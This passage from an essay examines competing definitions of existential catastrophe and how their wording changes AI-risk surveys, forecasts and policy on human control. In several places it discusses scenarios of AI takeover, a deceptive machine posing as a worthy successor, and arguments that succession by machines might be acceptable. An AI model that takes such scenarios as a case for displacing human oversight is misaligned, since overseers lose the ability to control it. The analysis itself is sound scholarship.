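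Another possibility is to change the definition, as Torres tentatively suggested, so that an existential catastrophe is one that strikes either the current population or any future population "that we care about". The extremist's victory would then count as a catastrophe, because it kills everyone now alive. The gradual evolution of humans into a wiser species would not, provided we liked what they became. But the definition depends on who "we" are. The extremist cares about the future population of extremists, and a transhumanist and a traditional conservative would care about different descendants. Torres had complained that facts could not settle disputes about "potential", and the new definition has a similar problem.

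Bostrom himself said in 2002 that a long delay in reaching a posthuman world might be a "shriek", because he had considered giving special weight to people now alive. Many of us strongly want not to die, so one could argue that a desirable posthuman world must include as many of today's people as possible. Even a smooth transition eighty years later would then be "a major existential risk", unless doctors had learned to extend life or many people had had their bodies frozen.

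Bostrom wrote in a footnote that about 150,000 people were dying every day. On this view, their deaths were already part of a possible existential disaster. That rate comes to about 55 million deaths a year, or 4.4 billion over eighty years. Bostrom did not endorse the view, saying that the "if" concealed a profound problem about value, which he would not try to solve there.

Concern for people now alive does not always favour caution. If a superintelligence built today had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end death from disease and old age, the expected deaths would be 1.6 billion out of eight billion people. If ten years of safety research would halve the risk, about 550 million people would die during the wait, and a 10 per cent risk to the remaining 7.45 billion would add 745 million expected deaths. The total would be about 1.3 billion, so waiting would be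 better for people now alive. But if the same research took twenty years, the total would be about 1.8 billion, and building the superintelligence today would be better for them.

The calculation is crude, and it makes the large assumption that a friendly superintelligence would end nearly all deaths. If it prevented only half of them, waiting would look much better. Someone who counts all future generations could also much more easily justify waiting twenty years, or two hundred, to halve the risk. People who want to centre the definition on living people, to protect them from a hostile successor, may not want the argument for haste that comes with it.

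### Dying out, being gone and leaving heirs

A decade later, in a 2025 article, Torres asked why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead. Nearly everybody agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short, but they disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would be a further loss.

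Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes, which Bostrom quotes, illustrates the disagreement. The outcomes are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit said most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization had only just begun and the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years.

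Torres calls views like Parfit's further-loss views and contrasts them with equivalence views, which hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. If an equivalence view is correct, the last 1 per cent of deaths are terrible for the same reason as the others, and nothing else is lost. It also follows that the end of humanity would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

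Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with genuinely good arguments, that it is wrong to have children. The last human dies about 120 years later. Someone with an equivalence view should have no objection, though one might wonder how freely anybody chooses when arguing with a mind so much cleverer than their own. Torres also describes views on which it would be better if humans no longer existed. Adding successors to these possibilities gives the following results:

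| What happens | Only the process matters | The lost future matters too | Human existence does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone and achieve nothing | Terrible | Terrible, and the future is lost | Terrible at the time, better afterwards |
| Machines kill everyone and then flourish | Just as terrible | Terrible, but much less is lost | Terrible at the time; afterwards it depends on what the machines do |
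| People freely stop having children and leave no successors | Not bad | Very bad | An improvement |
| People freely stop having children and leave worthy successors | Not bad | Little or no loss | Depends on what the successors do |

The dispute over species-neutral definitions is unimportant to someone who thinks only the process matters, because the killing is equally bad whether it leaves a splendid successor or an empty planet. To someone who thinks the lost future matters too, the successor may matter more than anything else. Someone who shared the attachments of Williams and Adams could regard even the peaceful transition in the last row as a great loss, which complicates this column.

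Torres notes that the two cases with successors might not count as human extinction in Bostrom's sense, and that killing every member of *Homo sapiens* would then be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction while one tries to preserve the species and the other works to replace it.

Extinction still matters on an equivalence view. Torres thinks that eight billion violent deaths would be worse than anyone can imagine, and that people have strong reasons to prevent them without any appeal to the far future. Dying out might also be worse than an ordinary disaster of the same size, because people could not comfort each other with the thought that the world will go on. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, the sole survivor of a plague grieves for poetry, science and laughter as well as for his friends.

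The last man's grief is also a difficulty for equivalence views. If extinction is bad only because people die and suffer, it is hard to see why he should mourn for poetry. Torres admits some sympathy for other views on this point. What the machines were like, and perhaps whether they had spread the plague, would probably determine whether it consoled him to know that they would go on writing poetry.

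### Speaking for everyone

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a small group of people has written its own moral beliefs into a term that is supposed to concern everybody. They trace the definition to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, and only some of them will be total utilitarians. Of the 760 people who answered a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom helped found, 90 per cent were men.

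Their most effective example is much like the common-sense utopia described earlier. Bostrom's definitions put a billion years of sustainable and equal life, without major technological progress, in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Bostrom also says that his four classes are of "comparable seriousness", which weakens the reply that two events can belong to the same category without being equally bad, as murder and theft are both crimes.

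Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes a similar complaint, despite strongly favouring the kind of ethics on which more good lives make a better world. Arepo argues that if everyone rejected this ethics and so stayed happily on Earth until the sun died, the usual definition would count their change of opinion as an existential catastrophe, which is an odd way to classify a philosophical disagreement.

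Later definitions refer only to "potential" or "expected value" and leave people to fill in the details. Cremer and Kemp think these definitions can be worse than Bostrom's, even though they look more neutral. Readers can see Bostrom's values and argue with them, but a writer who leaves "potential" undefined may bring in the same values without noticing. Cremer and Kemp also think Toby Ord's plan is circular. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe from existential risks first and then reflect at length on what its potential is, but people cannot know that their potential is safe until they have some idea of what it is.

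Ord could answer that they don't need a complete idea. Almost everyone would agree that an asteroid impact that kills us all must be on the list. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction but say that people soon disagree about other risks. Someone who wants to overcome human biology sees a danger in slowing technology down, while others see a danger in speeding it up. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century, yet his recommended policies include research into aligned artificial general intelligence but not a halt to its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that transhumanist hopes influence that choice. Such hopes may play a part, but someone could also recommend the research because they doubted that a halt would hold.

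Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how humans might die out from the ethics of whether that would be bad, and both from the question of what kind of society is best. They want extinction research to focus on *Homo sapiens*. Researchers can study living humans and ask them what future they want, but they can't do either with posthumans. This focus would make the field more scientific and let more people have a say in it.

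Defining the risk as the extinction of *Homo sapiens* seems right as a way to organize research. Estimating the chance that the species will die out this century does not require a theory of value, and a transhumanist and a Buddhist monk could use the same figure. But choosing to protect the species is also a moral decision. It excludes uploads and altered descendants before anyone has asked whether they matter. Humanity would also count as safe if a superintelligence conserved a few humans as people conserve pandas. Cremer and Kemp would leave such cases to the study of good and bad societies, and suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value reject. They would still need a term for a permanent dystopia, and people already use "existential catastrophe".

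Critics also acknowledge that a moral view's popularity is no evidence of whether it is true, since the abolition of slavery was once a minority cause. They fear that a few people will take risks on behalf of everyone else because of a theory that may be wrong. Bostrom thinks that most of the world's population would come to support efforts against existential risk if they deliberated reasonably. That is plausible for asteroids and engineered plagues, but much less obvious for permanent stagnation, which many people might not consider a disaster.

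Other critics think the usual language is still too human. A commenter on Arepo's post asked why writers refer to "humanity" and "future people" when they could say "all sentient beings", and compared this to the old use of "mankind" to include women. Ord has explained that he means to include other moral agents, but the commenter said readers would still picture humans.

### Putting suffering first

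People who give priority to preventing suffering don't think it matters which species suffers. They object to counting lost potential as a loss. Nobody would exist in an empty galaxy to miss the wonderful lives that might have filled it, but some of the inhabitants of a populated galaxy would almost certainly suffer.

Torres summarizes the philosopher David Benatar's general argument for preferring nonexistence. Existence brings pleasure, which is good, and pain, which is bad, while nonexistence brings neither. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even when nobody enjoys it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that nonexistence is partly good and in no way bad, so it is better than any life containing pain. Critics can reply that if the absence of pain is good when nobody exists, one could equally say that the absence of pleasure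 is bad.

Others think the world happens to be very bad. Torres cites estimates that 735 million people are malnourished and 50 million live in modern slavery. Because this pessimism depends on such facts, a successor civilization that abolished hunger and slavery would remove the grounds for it, though not for Benatar's pessimism unless it also abolished pain.

Hardly anyone with these views would want a machine to kill everyone. Benatar accepts extinction if people die out by choosing not to have children, but not if they are killed. He allows that it might be right to create some new people so that the last generation would be less miserable. According to Torres, almost no advocates of human extinction have called for killing everyone, though the Gaia Liberation Front has done so for the sake of the environment.

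Williams argues that the impartial concern for suffering behind some of these views could have appalling consequences. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams says that if we felt what this observer felt, even for a few seconds, the experience would be an unendurable nightmare, and we would annihilate the planet if we could. He concludes that the observer is a bad guide. He thinks our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our sanity rather than a prejudice.

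Singer replied that an ideal observer would take on happiness as well as suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to want the planet destroyed. Grau doubts that the happiness would help much. He cites *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make all of humanity happy, and Alyosha says no.

Alyosha's answer has large consequences for a civilization on the scale Bostrom imagines. Suppose worthy successors create 10¹⁶ lives and only one in a million is wretched. That would still be ten billion wretched lives, more than the number of people alive today. A total utilitarian would regard this future as a triumph. Somebody who agreed with Alyosha might think that nobody should bring it about, even if the successors were far kinder and wiser than humans.

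In the notes to his 2013 article, Bostrom mentions that his grid of risks could have a further level of severity, "hellish", for states much worse than death, but he does not explore it. Without that level, the definition puts an empty galaxy and a galaxy full of torture in the same category, because both have lost their potential. For somebody whose priority is preventing suffering, these may be close to the best and the worst possible outcomes, so a term that covers both is of little use for deciding what to prevent.

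A separate term for disasters of suffering would help, though people would still disagree about where to apply it. Arepo imagines a universe of happy people who occasionally allow themselves a moment of sadness about their ancestors. With enough people, their total sadness would be astronomical and would count as a catastrophe under a sufficiently strict ethics.

In another note, Bostrom writes that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in case it decides after long and careful thought that a quick end would be better than going on. He considers such a decision fairly unlikely and warns against making it by mistake. The suggestion extends his case for keeping options open to people who doubt that existence is worthwhile. They can reply that people and animals will suffer while humanity deliberates. The option may also disappear. A civilization confined to one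 planet could perhaps agree to end itself, but one spread across a galaxy would find this almost impossible, because a single dissenting colony could start again.

Those who put suffering first might also rank successors very differently from most of the writers discussed so far. Someone concerned only with suffering might think the unconscious machines that Leslie dreaded would be the best heirs we could have, as long as nobody had to die to make way for them and they never created anything that could feel pain.

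## How the choice of definition changes surveys, forecasts and policy

In November 2026, researchers asked 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They reported an overall answer of 10 per cent in a paper titled *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). But under Bostrom's definition, either of those outcomes could happen without an existential catastrophe if a good enough successor took over, and an existential catastrophe could happen without either of them.

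Existential risk is often equated with extinction risk. People who follow AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", which Wikipedia defines as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Wikipedia also lists well-known people's answers, such as 50 per cent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes these answers as estimates of the risk of human extinction, though it quotes Wikipedia's broader definition in a footnote. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, makes the substitution explicit. It gives Bostrom's broad definition, then explains that it will use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably because it covers only extinction.

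### Surveys of AI researchers

The question for the language models came from a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similar disempowerment. The second asked for the probability of the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the first.

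*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the first version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The median was also 5 per cent for the version with a time limit, but 10 per cent for the one about losing control. The higher figure is odd, because a disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but they evidently weren't working out what each phrase logically implied. Perhaps the mention of losing control brought a particular story to mind.

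The survey also asked everyone about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38 per cent of respondents gave these at least a 10 per cent chance if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the people who made forecasts about AI progress in 2025 put the chance of such outcomes above 10 per cent. Because the wording gives human extinction only as an example, one respondent might include a permanent dictatorship and another a long economic depression.

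Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions and to its financial links with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result, but it doesn't show how many respondents would have minded being succeeded by something better.

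These answers are three years old, and newer ones come from less representative groups. At a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the first question was between 40 and 60 per cent, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The language models' answer is twice the researchers' median, but it adds little independent evidence because the models were trained on human writing, probably including writing about this survey.

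In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and researchers in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. High estimates are to be expected from people who had chosen to work on the problem. In their comments, three respondents read a species-neutral idea into this question about humans. One would not count a future as disempowerment if it still reflected what humans would want after careful thought, even if no humans like us were around. Another excluded the deliberate empowerment of a successor species that kept many of our values. A third put extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad. The median does not show how many others interpreted the question in this way.

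### Forecasts that count people

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided much of this ambiguity by defining extinction as a human population below 5,000. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and also the chance that it would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years:

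| Group | AI kills over 10% of humans | AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (median) | 12% | 3% |

The forecasts predate ChatGPT and so are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a definition can matter, because nearly the same people answered both questions. The experts thought the lesser disaster four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters more than five times as likely.

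A forecast of existential catastrophe need not fall between the two figures. If machines took over for good and killed fewer than a tenth of us, it would count under neither question, however bleak the future became. A population count is much easier to check than the value of the future, which is a great advantage in a tournament, but it needs a rule about who counts as a person. If everyone had moved into a computer by 2100, the population would be either eight billion or zero, depending on whether uploads are human.

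A "catastrophe" can also be much smaller than this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI late in 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion.

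### Surveys about value

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey came closest to Bostrom's wording. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term problems with AI, and 44 replied. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, he asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". One question gave the cause as too little technical safety research, and the other gave it as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

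Neither question is limited to outcomes in which people die. One respondent, who gave 15 per cent to the first and 50 per cent to the second, was partly thinking of a world in which human preferences are so easily shaped that AI turns them into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. People in that world would be content, though they would have disliked it if they had reflected on their values slightly differently. The respondent admitted that this was not a central example. The scenario resembles *Brave New World*, and a survey about extinction would not cover it.

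Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, put a similar question to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020. The 75 who replied gave a median probability of 10 per cent and a mean of 23 per cent for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger's results would lead one to expect higher figures, since this question allowed for more causes. The figures may be lower because some respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the survey defined the term.

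### One set of beliefs, six answers

Suppose someone thinks that four unusual futures are possible this century, and gives them these chances:

- **Extermination (4 per cent):** Machines kill everyone and do nothing worthwhile afterwards.
- **Succession (2 per cent):** People freely choose to leave the world to machines and stop having children. The machines are conscious, happy and varied, and they build a splendid civilization.
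- **Tyranny (6 per cent):** A few people use obedient machines to rule everyone else, harshly and for ever.
- **Zoo (3 per cent):** Machines take over for good against our wishes. They keep some humans in comfort and waste the rest of the universe.

The remaining 85 per cent goes to futures that nobody would call a catastrophe. The person's answer to a survey would then depend on its wording:

| What the question counts | Extermination | Succession | Tyranny | Zoo | Answer |
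|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of all Earth-originating intelligent life | No | No | No | No | 0% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans | Yes | Yes | No | No | 6% |
| Human extinction or disempowerment of the species | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 9% |
| The same, because humans could not control AI | Yes | No | No | Yes | 7% |
| Drastic loss of value because AI did not do as intended | Yes | No | No | Yes | 7% |
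| Existential catastrophe in the 2002 sense | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 13% |

The good machine civilization counts as a disaster under two of the six wordings, because those two concern only what happens to humans. Some of the other entries are debatable. Nearly every member of the species loses power in the tyranny, so a respondent might reasonably call that disempowerment and answer 15 per cent instead of 9. Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least 25 per cent is not comparable with these figures because it covered every cause and had no deadline.

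Two people who put existential risk at 6 and 13 per cent may make the same predictions about what will happen but define the term differently. People may also give the same answer while fearing different outcomes, which matters more if they are choosing a policy together.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum voted on whether to put more effort into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. The poll used the definition in the first row of the table, which treats extinction as the end of intelligent life from Earth. One voter complained in the *Discussion Thread* that, under this definition, AI could wipe out biological humans without causing extinction, as long as the AI survived, and decided to ignore the definition. Another participant thought extinction in this sense was much less than 1 per cent likely this century, because it was so hard to imagine AI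 destroying everything including itself.

The poll's wording moved most work on AI safety from one side of the vote to the other. People who had thought their work was preventing extinction found that it counted as improving futures in which "we" survive. As a compromise, an organizer suggested counting a takeover by unconscious machines as extinction, but not a takeover by morally valuable digital minds. Somebody objected that this built a moral judgement into the question, but any wording that makes the answer depend on a successor's quality does the same.

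### How people judge extinction

Most people have never had to choose between these definitions, but some experiments suggest what they care about. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's claim that the last deaths in a catastrophe would make the greatest difference, because they would also end humanity's future. The 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students.

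Participants in the study by Schubert and colleagues thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover. More of them found it uniquely bad when the experimenters prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, or described an extinction that caused less direct harm. They also judged it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering.

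This gives some support to Bostrom's view that the quality of the future matters, though only once people think about it. These comparisons set extinction against human recovery, so it is harder to tell how people would judge a takeover by good machines. Those who focus on the deaths would presumably condemn a violent takeover just as strongly if the killers went on to build a utopia. How people would judge a peaceful succession may depend on whether they think a utopia has to be for humans.

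### From extinction to human control

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not specify whose extinction. Nearly every reader will have thought of humans, but a transhumanist who hoped for worthy successors could sign it, and so could someone who cared only about people now alive. This ambiguity is useful in a petition, but it becomes a problem if machines ever arrive that some signatories would welcome as heirs and others would not.

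The statement also leaves out disasters with survivors. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, treats the lasting loss of human influence as the catastrophe. According to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the danger may come from several interacting social systems, each drifting away from human control. For example, a government that taxes automated companies and relies on automated soldiers no longer needs its citizens to work or fight, so it can ignore them. Companies that sell mostly to other automated companies can do the same. This could all happen without anyone planning a takeover.

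By the 2002 standard, this loss of influence is not yet an existential catastrophe, because that depends on what the systems go on to do. Little potential would be lost if they supported an enormous variety of good lives, human or otherwise, but there is no particular reason why they would. A world in which competition favors companies and governments that spend nothing on people looks much like the early stages of Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, so people who use a species-neutral definition also have good reason to worry about it.

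By November 2026, heads of state and of AI companies were also talking about control. Xi Jinping said at a meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

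In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, wrote that it would sooner give up on superintelligence altogether than lose "humanity's control over its own future" by building it. Constantin (2026) explains their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The post does not specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

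Altman and Brockman warn that even a "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They consider the loss of control reason enough not to build such a machine, even though under Bostrom's definition it would cause no catastrophe if it produced an excellent future.

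If nobody ever built superintelligence, and humanity could not reach technological maturity without it, Bostrom's later definition would count this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone was happy. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Bostrom also wants to keep options open and thinks even a long delay would lose little. Altman and Brockman would loosen their limits as human abilities grow, so their plan leaves room for people to enhance themselves. They would eventually have to decide whether a greatly altered human, or an upload, still counts as one of the people in control.

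Human control would prevent the extermination and the zoo in the earlier example, and it would protect people now alive from a machine that had only pretended to be a worthy successor. Permanent control would also rule out the succession, which Bostrom would allow. Taken literally, Xi's "always" means permanent control, though diplomats probably weren't considering the far future.

It does nothing to prevent the tyranny, because humans control the machines throughout. Of the 59 respondents at the February summit, 43 wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeovers by misaligned machines. Some had recently read papers by colleagues arguing for these priorities, and most already shared a similar outlook, so the figures are weak evidence about expert opinion in general. But a treaty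 that aimed to prevent every kind of existential catastrophe from AI would have to specify which humans were in control and how the rest could remove them.
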